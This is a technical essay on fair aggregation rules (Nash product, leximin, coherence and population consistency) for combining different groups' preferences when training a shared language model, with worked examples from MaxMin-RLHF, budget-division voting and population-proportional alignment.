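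A rule can meet all these conditions and still be unfair. Lensberg constructs one with $f_1(u_1) = e^{u_1}$ and $f_2(u_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log u_2$. If the two groups can reach any utilities with $u_1^2 + u_2^2 \leq 1$, the rule picks about (0.90, 0.43). If everything they can reach becomes five times as large, it picks about (5.00, 0.13), so group 2 loses although its opportunities have grown. Homogeneity rules this out by requiring the chosen utilities to grow by the same factor as the feasible ones. The rule must then maximise

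$$\sum_i \frac{w_i u_i^p}{p} \quad (p < 1,\ p \neq 0) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i w_i \log u_i,$$

which are the weighted versions of the power means and the geometric mean. As $p$ approaches 1, the rule approaches the weighted sum, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the worst-off rule.

The weights matter less as $p$ falls. Suppose A has a weight of 0.1 and B has 0.9, and the rule must choose between utilities of (1, 5) and (2, 2). At $p = -3$ it picks (1, 5), which B prefers, but at $p = -4$ it picks (2, 2). *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which concerns whose preferences a developer should collect, proves that, under its assumptions, the weighted and unweighted rules both pick the allocation that is best for the worst-off group once the exponent is low enough. A developer who wants entitlements to count therefore can't set $p$ very low.

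#### The Nash product and leximin

Nash singled out his product using a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options the rule didn't pick never changes its choice. Critics found this implausible for bargaining, where losing a good option can weaken a party's position. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) replaces the condition with coherence and shows that the Nash product is the only rule that is Pareto optimal, anonymous, scale invariant and coherent. Scale invariance means that multiplying one group's utilities by a positive number multiplies its result by that number and changes nothing else, so the groups don't need a common unit.

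According to Lensberg's thesis, this version of the theorem requires infinitely many potential groups. With a finite number, other rules also qualify, but requiring continuity excludes them if there are at least three potential groups.

Replacing scale invariance with a monotonicity condition leaves only leximin. The condition requires that a group not lose when new options let it reach more at given utilities for the others, without extending what the others can reach. The Nash product violates this condition. Suppose A and B can reach any utilities that add up to at most 2, except that A can't have more than 1. The Nash product picks (1, 1). Now let (0.8, 1.6) become possible, along with mixtures of it and the old outcomes. At every level of B's utility, A can reach at least as much as before, but the Nash product picks the new outcome and A drops to 0.8. Leximin stays at (1, 1). A developer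 who accepts the other conditions must choose between the Nash product, which needs no common unit, and leximin, which never penalises a group for having better options.

### When only one outcome is left

The test is informative only if the remaining groups still have a choice. Lensberg's free-disposal condition helps ensure that they do, but a developer often can't lower one group's utility from a shared model without affecting the others.

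In the earlier example, A, B and C wanted scores of 0, 10 and 20 and lost utility with distance from them. With C held at its utility under the weighted mean, A and B could choose only between 7 and 33, and both prefer 7. The same happens with any other score between 0 and 20, because the only alternative that gives C the same utility is above 20. Any rule that respects unanimous preferences therefore passes when C leaves, however it chose the original score. If B leaves instead, the choice is between 7 and 13. A prefers 7 and C prefers 13, so the test checks slightly more.

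A model has more freedom if it can vary its answers. If a prompt has two possible answers and a group prefers one of them, holding that group at its average utility determines how often the model gives each answer. With three answers, one degree of freedom usually remains, and holding another group's utility fixed removes it. A model that answers thousands of prompts has much more freedom, because it can make up for group C's loss on one prompt with a gain on another.

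### Groups that are indifferent

A related test applies even in cases that coherence doesn't cover. If a group is equally well off under two outcomes, its presence shouldn't affect the choice between them. Lensberg traces this condition, also known as independence of unconcerned individuals, to Marcus Fleming in 1952. Rules that add up a function of each group's utility pass because an indifferent group adds the same amount to both totals. Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that, with at least three groups, a continuous ranking that passes must come from such a sum.

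Suppose A and B get utilities of (1, 5) under one outcome and (2, 2) under another, while C gets 0 either way.

| Rule | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 5), by 6 to 4 | (1, 5), by 6 to 4 |
| Nash product | Tie at 0 | (1, 5), by 5 to 4 |
| Worst-off rule | Tie at 0 | (2, 2), by 2 to 1 |
| Leximin | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The worst-off rule fails because C's utility is the lowest under both outcomes, so the difference between A's 1 and A's 2 doesn't affect the result. It would also fail if C had 0.5 or any other utility up to 1. The rule doesn't treat C's misfortune as a reason to favour equality between the others, though one could argue that it is. It would even accept (2, 2, 0) when (3, 3, 0) was available.

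The Nash product fails only when C's utility is exactly zero. If it is 0.5, the products are 2.5 and 2, so the rule picks (1, 5) with or without C. But a utility of zero can easily occur in practice. If a developer measures utility as the gain over the starting model, a group that is indifferent between all answers always has zero, and the product is zero for every possible model. Lensberg's theorem excludes this case by requiring an outcome that gives everyone more than zero. A developer can avoid it by leaving out any group that has nothing to gain.

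### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the worst-off rule to preference training. The paper proves that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences, with a lower bound on the error that rises as the group's share of the population falls. It demonstrates the problem with film reviews, where a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not make them concise.

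Their method fits a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\min_g \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \Big\},$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Methods of this kind generally need to know who belongs to which group, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out. MaxMin-RLHF can instead estimate the groups from the comparisons, but then removing some people from the data may change how it groups the rest.

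MaxMin-RLHF is coherent if the reward models stay fixed and training finds the optimum. The penalty ensures that only one model achieves the highest minimum. If A and B choose a model that keeps C's value the same and doesn't reduce the lower of their own two values, the overall minimum doesn't fall either, so they must have chosen the original model.

But it can fail badly when a group is indifferent. Suppose A scores answers X and Y at 4 and 2, B scores them at 3 and 1, and C scores both at 0. The starting model gives each answer half of the time, and $\tau$ is 1. Without C, training raises the share of X to 88%. With C, the lowest value is always C's, and only the penalty affects it, so the best choice is to stay at the starting model. X remains at 50%, although A and B both prefer it and C is indifferent. If C had scored both answers at 10, its presence would have made no difference.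 Yet those scores express the same preferences, because reward scores have no common zero.

*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective corresponds to a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights chosen to make the best achievable total as small as possible. We can therefore also describe the failure in this example as a change in weights. C gets all the weight when it is present, and B gets all of it when C is absent.

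A result in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) suggests that this problem isn't confined to contrived examples. The paper proves that, in its setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal distribution of answers is the most spread out (has the highest entropy). If the starting model already gives varied answers, a nearly indifferent group will tend to have such a distribution, so the method may give priority to the group that cares least.

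The worst-off group also depends on what the developer averages. *APPA* (2026), a method that adapts how it combines group rewards during training, averages each group's scores over all the test questions and measures fairness by the lowest average. Suppose one model scores 1 and 0 on two questions for group A, and 0 and 1 for group B. Another scores 0.4 on both questions for both groups. The first model has the higher minimum, 0.5 against 0.4, although it scores 0 for one group on each question.

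#### Small groups and shared traits

The choice of rule makes little difference to how fast errors shrink as data accumulate. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) studies a method that maximises the Nash product of several parties' rewards, and proves that replacing the product with the average or the minimum leaves this rate unchanged. But all of these rules need accurate reward estimates for every group, and a small group supplies few comparisons.

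Mukherjee and his co-authors repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the population. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate for training to serve the group well, even though the objective prioritized the worst-off group.

Their alternative assumes that the groups share underlying traits but value them differently. It writes the parameters of group $g$'s reward as

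$$\theta_g = B\,w_g,$$

where the columns of $B$ represent the traits and $w_g$ contains the group's own weights for them, which are non-negative and add up to 1. In practice, $B$ is an extra layer on top of a frozen language model, followed by a separate output for each group. Everyone's comparisons help to train the shared layer, so a small group's data mainly has to determine its few trait weights. The language model is then trained with the same max-min objective as before.

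Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in their reward estimates shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas in MaxMin-RLHF it shrinks only as each group's own data grows. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, their method improved win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest advantage when the minority was small. Serving the worst-off group instead of the average still takes extra data. The bound on the extra data grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in entropy between the groups' ideal distributions, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by sixteen.

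Sharing traits makes the coherence test harder to apply. In MaxMin-RLHF with known groups, deleting C's data leaves the reward models of A and B unchanged. With a shared layer, deleting C's data changes the estimated rewards of A and B, so any change in the outcome might come from the new estimates rather than the max-min rule. To test the rule itself, a developer would have to fit the shared layer once on everyone's data and keep it fixed when a group leaves.

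## Dividing the model's outputs among groups

A model's answers can be divided among groups much like a pooled budget. Many people would be happy with several kinds of answer, so there is usually more than one way to use their share.

Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, study how a group of voters can divide a fixed total among several options. The total can be money for sports clubs, hours in a timetable or probability, which for a language model is divided among kinds of answer. Each of the $n$ voters controls $1/n$ of the total and approves one or more options. A voter's utility is the combined share of the options they approve.

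### Three rules and one set of ballots

Twelve voters choose among four options. Four of them approve a and b, four approve only a, two approve b and c, one approves c and d, and one approves only d.

Under uncoordinated equal shares, or equal shares for short, each voter splits their twelfth equally among the options they approve. Option a gets 4/12 from the four voters who approve only a and 2/12 from the four who approve both a and b, for a total of 6/12.

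Aziz and colleagues recommend the maximum payment rule. Each round selects the option approved by the most voters who still have money, and those voters spend all their money on it. In this example, eight voters approve a, so it is selected first and gets 8/12. Of the four remaining voters, three approve c and two approve b, so c gets 3/12. The last voter's money goes to d, which gets 1/12. Half of the voters approve b, but it gets nothing because all six spend their money on a or c.

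The Nash rule picks the shares with the largest product of the voters' utilities. Voters can reach this result by repeated adjustment, starting from a split that gives every option something, such as equal shares. In each round, voters divide their money among the options they approve in proportion to what those options received in the previous round, until the amounts settle. For example, the voters who approve a and b first see that a has twice as much as b, so they give two thirds of their money to a. By the end, they give it five sevenths.

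| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Maximum payment | 66.7% | 0% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Nash | 57.1% | 22.9% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

If every voter approved only one option, all three rules would divide the total in proportion to the number of supporters.

### A city and its districts

A city could ask all its residents how to fund the local sports clubs, or it could give each district its part of the budget and let it hold its own vote. If the city-wide result conflicts with what the districts would have chosen, the districts have a reason not to take part in the city-wide vote. Aziz and colleagues therefore want the result for the whole group to be consistent with the results for its parts. They add that this consistency makes a result easier to explain, since the council can justify a club's share by pointing to the district votes.

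This is population consistency, which does for amounts what the separability test does for rankings. It comes in three strengths. Weak population consistency applies only when two separate groups of voters would choose exactly the same division, and it requires the combined vote to choose that division too. This guarantees very little, because if a club gets all the money in one district's vote and 99% in the other's, the weak form still allows the citywide vote to give it nothing.

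Strong population consistency covers every case. Write $f(A, x)$ for the share that option $x$ gets from the ballots $A$, and $A + A'$ for the ballots of two separate groups combined. For every option, the combined share must lie between the two separate shares:

$$\min\{f(A, x), f(A', x)\} \leq f(A + A', x) \leq \max\{f(A, x), f(A', x)\}.$$

Ranked population consistency applies the same inequality to fewer options. We list the options in each district from the largest share to the smallest, and the inequality must hold for every option that comes before the lists first differ. If different options have the largest share in the two districts, the inequality doesn't have to hold for any option.

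Equal shares satisfies the strong form because an option's share in the city is the average of its district shares, weighted by each district's number of voters. The maximum payment rule satisfies the ranked form for a similar reason. As long as two districts fund the same options in the same order, the number of voters in the city with money left for each option is the sum of the district numbers. The city then follows the same order, and each of these options gets the weighted average of its district shares.

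The Nash rule satisfies only the weak form. If a division has the largest product in each of two districts, it also has the largest product in the city, but this doesn't cover cases where the rule selects different divisions for the two districts. Aziz and colleagues give an example in which option a gets the largest share in both districts, 60% in one and 60.8% in the other, and the order of the other options is the same in both. In the city, option a gets only 55.8%.

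In a larger example, b gets no money in either district but gets 32% of the city's budget. In the second district, 200 of the 202 voters approve both a and b, and the Nash rule funds a rather than b because one other voter approves only a. Those 200 voters are equally satisfied if money moves from a to b, and in the city this move helps 49 voters from the first district who approve b but not a.

Some established rules fail even the weak form. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each voter pays for whichever of their approved options has the most supporters overall. Consider two districts of ten voters:

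| Ballot | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6 |
| a and c | 4 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 2 |
| b and c | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 |

In both districts, a gets 60%, b gets 30% and c gets 10%. The District 2 voter who approves b and c gives their share to b, which has three supporters there against two for c. In the city as a whole, c has seven supporters and b has six, so this voter switches to c, and the split becomes 60%, 25% and 15%. The maximum payment rule avoids this change because it doesn't count the four supporters of c whose shares have already gone to a.

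### Four voters and unanimous approval

The strong form conflicts with a very modest requirement. A rule is unanimous if it gives the whole total to an option that every voter approves when no other option has everyone's approval. Aziz and colleagues prove that no unanimous rule is strongly population consistent, using four voters:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$, $b_1$ |
| 2 | $a_1$, $b_2$ |
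| 3 | $a_2$, $b_1$ |
| 4 | $a_2$, $b_2$ |

Suppose voters 1 and 2 form one district and voters 3 and 4 form another. Voters 1 and 2 agree only on $a_1$, and voters 3 and 4 agree only on $a_2$, so a unanimous rule gives $a_1$ the first district's entire budget and $a_2$ the second's. Since $b_1$ and $b_2$ get nothing in either district, strong consistency requires that they also get nothing when all four vote together.

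The voters can also be divided into one district with voters 1 and 3 and another with voters 2 and 4. The first pair agrees only on $b_1$ and the second only on $b_2$, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ get nothing in either district and must get nothing overall. All four options therefore have a share of zero, which leaves the whole budget unallocated.

Equal shares avoids the contradiction because it violates unanimity. For voters 1 and 2 alone, it gives half of the budget to $a_1$ and a quarter each to $b_1$ and $b_2$. Both voters have a utility of 75%, although spending everything on $a_1$ would give them 100%. The loss can be much larger. If ten voters all approve one option, and each also approves nine that nobody else approves, the common option gets only 10% of the budget and each voter's utility is 19%.

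Aziz and colleagues use two standards to measure how fairly the rules treat groups. Average fair share requires that any group of voters who all approve some option have an average utility at least equal to the group's fraction of the electorate. The core requires that no group could make some members better off and none worse off using only its own part of the total. The table gives the factor by which each rule can fall short.

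| Rule | Population consistency | Can extra support lower an option's share? | Average fair share | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Weak | Yes | Met exactly | Met exactly |
| Maximum payment | Ranked | No | 2 | Grows with $\log n$ |
| Equal shares | Strong | No | Grows with $n$ | Grows with $n$ |
| Conditional utilitarian | None | No | Grows with $n$ | Grows with $n$ |

The maximum payment rule is a compromise between the first and third rows. Its main weakness is inefficiency, since it sometimes picks a division when another would be better for every voter. Aziz and colleagues also look for improvements among a family of similar rules that let voters spread their money over several rounds. The fairest rule in the family has each voter pay each successive option a third as much as the one before, which lowers the factor for average fair share from 2 to 1.5. But under that rule, an option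 can lose money by gaining a supporter. Only the maximum payment rule and equal shares avoid this defect within the family.

### Taking some of the voters alone

To apply the coherence test, we treat the voters as claimants and count what each one paid as their share of the total. If some voters leave after paying, the others should spend their own money as they did before.

Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {a}, {b} and {b}, respectively. Under the maximum payment rule, b has three supporters and gets three quarters of the budget, including the first voter's quarter. The second voter's quarter goes to a. If the third and fourth voters leave, a has two supporters and b has one, so the first voter's share also goes to a. The table shows how each rule divides the half of the budget that the first two voters control.

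| Rule | Result for all four voters | Paid by the first two | Paid by the first two when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment | a 25%, b 75% | a 25%, b 25% | a 50%, b 0% |
| Nash | a 33.3%, b 66.7% | a 33.3%, b 16.7% | a 50%, b 0% |
| Equal shares | a 37.5%, b 62.5% | a 37.5%, b 12.5% | a 37.5%, b 12.5% |

Only equal shares is coherent. The maximum payment rule fails even though it satisfies ranked population consistency, which does not apply here because the first two voters would rank a first and the other two would rank b first. The Nash product also fails, although it passed the earlier test for utilities. In that test the people who left kept their level of satisfaction, but here they keep only the money they paid, so the reduced problem is different.

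The first voter has a utility of 100% in every case, so the change doesn't make this voter worse off. The rule uses the voter's flexibility to help whoever else is present, which may be a good reason to tolerate the incoherence.

The four voters from the impossibility proof also show that no unanimous rule can avoid such failures. Unanimity requires voters 1 and 2 to both pay for $a_1$ when they are alone, and voters 1 and 3 to both pay for $b_1$ when they are alone. To be coherent, the rule would need voter 1 to spend the same money on both $a_1$ and $b_1$ when all four vote, which is impossible.

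Coherence leaves almost no choice of rule for dividing a budget. Applied to a single voter, it requires that the voter's payments depend only on their own ballot. If the rule also treats all options alike and has voters pay only for options they approve, each voter must split their money equally among those options, which is the equal shares rule. Coherence does not restrict seat rules in this way, because a party left alone with its seats has nothing to decide, while a voter left alone with a quarter of the budget can still spend it in several ways.

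Probabilities are easier to divide coherently when each person holds their own. In *Rawlsian Assignments*, Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2026) study housing cooperatives that assign apartments by lottery, so each family has its own probability of getting each apartment. When a family leaves, it keeps its probabilities, and the other families divide the remaining probability of each apartment. The paper proposes a rule that gives priority to the families facing the worst outcomes, and this rule is coherent.

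The probabilistic serial rule is also coherent. Under this rule, all families collect probability at the same speed, each from its favourite apartment that still has some left. If a family leaves with what it collected, each apartment still runs out at the same moment for the others. Letting families choose in a random order is incoherent when there are four or more families. These rules can all respect a shared favourite without giving it to everyone, because only one family can live in each apartment. Voters who approve the same option, however, all benefit from its whole share, so the best use of one voter's money depends on the others' ballots.

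### Estimating shares from comparisons

Preference datasets seldom contain approval ballots. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes population-proportional alignment, a way to divide a model's answers using only anonymous pairwise comparisons. It assumes that each person has a complete ranking of the possible answers and puts everyone with the same favourite in one group. Ideally, each answer's share of the model's outputs would equal the fraction of people who rank it first.

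Standard training can be far from this ideal, because RLHF can exaggerate majorities. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) can do the same. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, so if 51% of people prefer X to Y, it produces X every time.

The proposed rule first finds an upper limit for the size of each group. If 30% of people rank X first, at least 30% must choose X in a comparison with any other answer. The lowest of X's win rates is therefore the largest possible size of its group. Writing $P(x \succ y)$ for the fraction of people who prefer $x$ to $y$, the limit for answer $x$ is

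$$u_x = \min_{y \neq x} P(x \succ y),$$

and the rule gives the answer an output share of

$$\pi(x) = \frac{u_x}{\sum_y u_y}.$$

The limits equal the group sizes when there are two answers, but with three, the comparisons may not determine how many people like each answer best. Suppose two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z, and two thirds prefer Y to Z. Each answer could be the favourite of one third of the people. Or two thirds could rank them X, Y, Z and one third Z, Y, X, so that Y is nobody's favourite. The limits for X, Y and Z are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in both cases, so the rule gives X half of the model's outputs and Y and Z a quarter each.

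#### The four axioms

The rule satisfies four axioms. One is monotonicity, which means that an answer never loses output share by moving up in someone's ranking. Another is Pareto efficiency, which means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets at least as large a share.

Population-proportional alignment requires each answer's share of the output to be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The rule guarantees a fraction of $1/\sum_y u_y$, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons. In the example, this fraction is 75%, so an answer that two thirds of people rank first gets at least half of the output.

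No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee each answer more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, where $M$ is the number of answers. If every comparison is a tie, half of the people might rank the same answer first, but the data would not show which answer it is. The rule guarantees at least $2/M$ because the limits for any two answers add up to at most 1. With ten answers, each gets at least 20% of its proportional share.

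The fourth axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a fraction $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's output share above $(1 + w)/2$. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives an example with three groups whose rankings are X, Y, Z (30%), Y, X, Z (45%) and Z, X, Y (25%). Under the Borda count, which RLHF follows if it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, X wins. If the second group pretends to rank X last, Y wins and becomes the model's only output. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises Y's share only from 36% to 45%, which is the group's share of the population.

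#### Experiments

The researchers tested the method on film rankings and on language models. The film experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and sampled 100,000 comparisons from them in each run. In the other three experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences. One used ten questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and two groups, with 80% and 20% of the population. The groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted in one experiment, and in whether they wanted a friendly style in the other.

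The table compares the proportional rule with standard methods. The win rate is how often people prefer the method's answer to a baseline, which was either a random film or the original language model's answer. The proportionality score is the lowest ratio of any answer's output share to the size of its group, so 1 is perfect.

| Experiment | Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
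| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| | NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| | Proportional rule | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 0.50 |

In the film results, proportionality lowers average satisfaction considerably. A developer can balance the two by multiplying each limit $u_x$ by $e^{\beta u_x}$ before calculating the shares. As $\beta$ increases, the win rate in the film results moves gradually from that of the proportional rule to that of RLHF.

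The language models are much less proportional than the exact rule. With ten colours, the rule guarantees a score of at least 0.2, but the trained model reached 0.09. With two groups, the rule would score 1, but the trained models reached 0.14 in the expertise experiment and 0.50 in the style experiment. If the smaller group was the under-represented one, it got about 3% of the answers in the first experiment and 10% in the second, instead of 20%. These scores don't isolate the effect of the rule, because training penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and another language model classified the answers to the general prompts.

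#### Population consistency and coherence

With two answers, the proportional rule gives each one exactly the share of people who prefer it, so it is coherent and strongly population consistent. With three, it can fail both coherence and the weakest form of population consistency. Take four people with these rankings:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c |
| 2 | c, b, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |
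| 4 | b, c, a |

Persons 1 and 2 both prefer b to a, so the limit for a is zero and the rule gives b and c half each. Persons 3 and 4 both prefer c to a, so the result is the same. Weak population consistency requires the same division when all four are taken together. But among the four, a wins a quarter of its comparisons with b and a quarter with c, so its limit is 1/4, while b and c have limits of 1/2. The rule therefore gives 20% to a and 40% each to b and c, although nobody ranks a first.

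This happens because each limit is a minimum. In each pair of people, a different rival keeps the limit for a at zero, but in the combined group neither rival beats a every time. When two groups of equal size are combined, an answer's new limit is at least the average of its limits in the separate groups, and it can be higher.

The same four people show that the rule is incoherent. If each pair applied the rule alone, persons 1 and 4 would give everything to b, and persons 2 and 3 would give everything to c. At least one of these pairs must hold part of the 20% that went to a, and on its own that pair would move its part to b or c.

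The failure comes from having to infer favourites from comparisons. If a developer asks people directly for their favourite kind of answer, the model can give each kind in proportion to the number who chose it. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, because it has the same effect as picking a person at random for each answer and following their choice. It satisfies all four axioms with perfect proportionality. It is also coherent and strongly population consistent, since each person's part of the output depends only on their own choice. It does not conflict with unanimity, because each person names only one favourite. However, the rule ignores everything below first place, so an answer that everybody ranks second gets no share.

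## Whether value aggregation should have to pass the test

A developer who requires coherence gives up some useful rules, including ones that shift weight towards the worst-served group or use one person's flexibility to help another. The arguments for accepting that loss come from cases where each claimant gets their own portion, so they need to be checked again for a model that all the groups share.

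### Fair parts of a fair division

*Dividing the indivisible* (Wintein and Heilmann 2018) makes the case for the coherence test with a story about a will. A landlord leaves 11 horses to Alice, 89 to Bob and 5 to Charlie, but thieves take 90 of the 105 horses just before he dies. The executor divides the other 15 by the largest remainder method, which gives the heirs 1, 13 and 1. Charlie collects his horse and leaves. Alice then objects that the same method, applied to the 14 horses left for her and Bob, gives her 2 and Bob 12. Her arithmetic is right, and the executor begins to doubt the method because he shares Balinski and Young's view that every part of a fair division should be fair.

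Wintein and Heilmann think he should. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and Hugh Lazenby developed a version of this view that avoids weighted lotteries for indivisible goods. Wintein and Heilmann argue that Lazenby's version leads to the largest remainder method, and they recommend Webster's method instead. Webster's method gives the heirs 2, 12 and 1, so Alice has no complaint when Charlie leaves.

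Alice's objection is hard to dismiss because it appeals only to the executor's own method. For the same reason, she can't raise it against a coherent method, even if that method is bad.

"Every part" could also refer to parts of the thing being divided. *Fairness and Aggregation* (Paseau and Saunders, 2015) argues that two divisions can each be fair in isolation and still add up to an unfair one, and that no non-trivial theory of fairness rules this out. *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018) replies that this argument overlooks theories based on cooperative games.

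The problem can easily arise with a language model. Suppose two groups, with 60% and 40% of the weight, disagree about how the model should answer each of two prompts. If the developer applies Webster's method to each prompt separately, the larger group gets its way both times. If the developer applies it to both prompts together, the groups' exact shares are 1.2 and 0.8 answers, which round to one each. Coherence across groups therefore doesn't stop a majority from winning on every prompt.

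For a shared score, the principle can't be applied until someone specifies what each group received. Requiring the score for A and B alone to equal the score for all three groups would avoid this step, but the same requirement would apply to each group by itself. Suppose a rule gives a lone group the score it wants. If A wants 0 and B wants 10, the joint score would have to be both 0 and 10. Such a rule can meet the requirement only if all the groups want the same score.

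### Protection from unrelated groups

Balinski and Young introduced coherence in 1977 and explained it in terms of two parties, which should always divide a given number of seats the same way. On this view, how Alice and Bob divide 14 horses shouldn't depend on the size of Charlie's claim.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show why coherence matters when groups can choose their partners. In their model, every possible coalition has a budget and divides it by the same rule. If that rule is coherent and never reduces anyone's share when the budget grows, two groups that both belong to two coalitions never rank those coalitions in opposite ways. Under such a rule, there is also always a stable way to sort the groups into coalitions, meaning that no set of groups would all prefer to form a new coalition.

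The rule that guaranteed every group 10% of the pool can cause such a disagreement. C's arrival moves one unit from A to B, so A wants to keep C out and B wants to let it in.

Disputes of this kind are unavoidable with a shared model. In the earlier example, A, B and C wanted scores of 0, 10 and 20, and C's presence raised the weighted mean from 3.75 to 7. Any increase between 0 and 10 is worse for A and better for B. The only way to prevent the dispute is to ignore what C wants, but C has its own view about the score, so it isn't an unrelated group.

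A and B have a stronger complaint if C's arrival changes the ratio of their weights, or if C decides the outcome despite having no preference between the options. For shared models, Balinski and Young's argument therefore supports keeping the groups' relative weights fixed, rather than the outcome. This is an inference, since they wrote only about seats.

### Results that can be explained

Balinski and Young also hoped that coherence and similar conditions would improve political debate. They wanted politicians to argue about the properties of methods instead of seat numbers, and to let the agreed properties determine the numbers. A coherent rule suits this approach because the executor can justify the result to any group of heirs by applying the same rule to their combined share.

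Reward models often have no agreed aggregation rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. The alternative loss functions of An and colleagues would make the choice of rule explicit.

But a developer can explain a result without coherence. In the example with the weighted mean, the developer can tell A and B that they would have had a score of 3.75 on their own, and that C's preference, with a weight of 0.2, accounts for the other 3.25 points. It would be much harder to explain why C's arrival had changed the weight of A relative to B.

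### Thomson's argument from solidarity

Economists disagree about whether coherence is a fairness condition. According to Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, some describe it as a principle of robustness or as an operational principle. In his 2012 article *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, William Thomson rejected the fairness interpretations that others had proposed and offered a different one, based on solidarity. Solidarity means that a change for which nobody in a group is responsible should not make some members better off and others worse off.

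If the groups are dividing money and C leaves with its award, A and B have the same total as before, so one of them can gain only if the other loses. Solidarity forbids that, so both awards must stay the same.

For utilities, the argument also needs efficiency. Suppose A and B choose again while C keeps the same utility. The original outcome is still available, so an efficient choice can't make either of them worse off without benefiting the other. Nor can either gain without the other losing, because C's utility is unchanged and the original outcome would then have been inefficient. Solidarity rules out the remaining possibility, that one gains and the other loses, so neither utility can change.

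This is a fairness reason to require coherence even when the groups share an outcome, but only if C's utility stays fixed. Keeping it fixed makes sense if all the groups will keep using the model and some want to renegotiate without harming the rest, but less sense if C has stopped using the model.

Coherence alone doesn't guarantee solidarity. Suppose a rule gives the whole pool to the first claimant on a fixed list if the pool is below €100, and to the last claimant otherwise. The rule is coherent because when claimants who received nothing leave, the pool stays the same and the same claimant still gets all of it. But if the pool grows from €99 to €101, the first claimant loses everything. The missing condition is the one mentioned above, that nobody's share falls when the pool grows.

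#### The dictatorship objection

Even solidarity doesn't make a rule fair. A rule that always gives everything to the first claimant on the list is coherent, and no share falls when the pool grows. The equivalent for a shared model is to follow A's preferences and consult B only when A is indifferent, and C only when both are. This rule also passes the separability test. If A prefers X to Y, and so do B and C under the same rule, the three together choose X because A does. (Random dictatorship, the rule at the end of the previous section, is different because it gives everyone the same chance of deciding.)

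The best reply is that coherence was never meant to be sufficient. A developer also needs a fair standard for comparing two claimants, such as equal treatment of equal entitlements, because coherence only extends the chosen standard to larger groups, even if that standard is unfair, as in a dictatorship. Webster's method extends ordinary rounding, and the Talmud rule extends an equal split of the disputed amount.

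Wintein and Heilmann treat coherence as necessary for fairness but not as sufficient, as their choice among divisor methods shows. Jefferson's and Adams's methods are both coherent, but they divide the horses differently. Jefferson's gives the three heirs 1, 14 and 0 horses, so Bob, the second, gets 15.7% of his claim and Charlie, the third, gets nothing. Adams's gives them 2, 12 and 1, so Bob gets 13.5% and Charlie gets 20%. Wintein and Heilmann consider a systematic bias towards large or small claims unfair, so they choose Webster's method, which has neither bias.

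### Common ground that appears only in the whole

The part-to-whole tests face a different objection, which is that combining groups can reveal support for an option that neither group would choose alone. Brandt, in *Voting Among Three Candidates*, gives an example with nine voters:

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
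| a, c, b | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In Group 1, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 4 votes to 2. The three options are in the same position, so we can suppose the rule picks a. Group 2 also picks a, which beats c by 2 to 1 and b by 3 to 0. But in the combined vote, c beats both a and b by 5 to 4.

A rule that always elects an option that beats every other in a majority vote must therefore choose c, although both groups chose a. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that every such rule sometimes fails in this way, even with only three options. *Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?* studies how often the problem is likely to occur.

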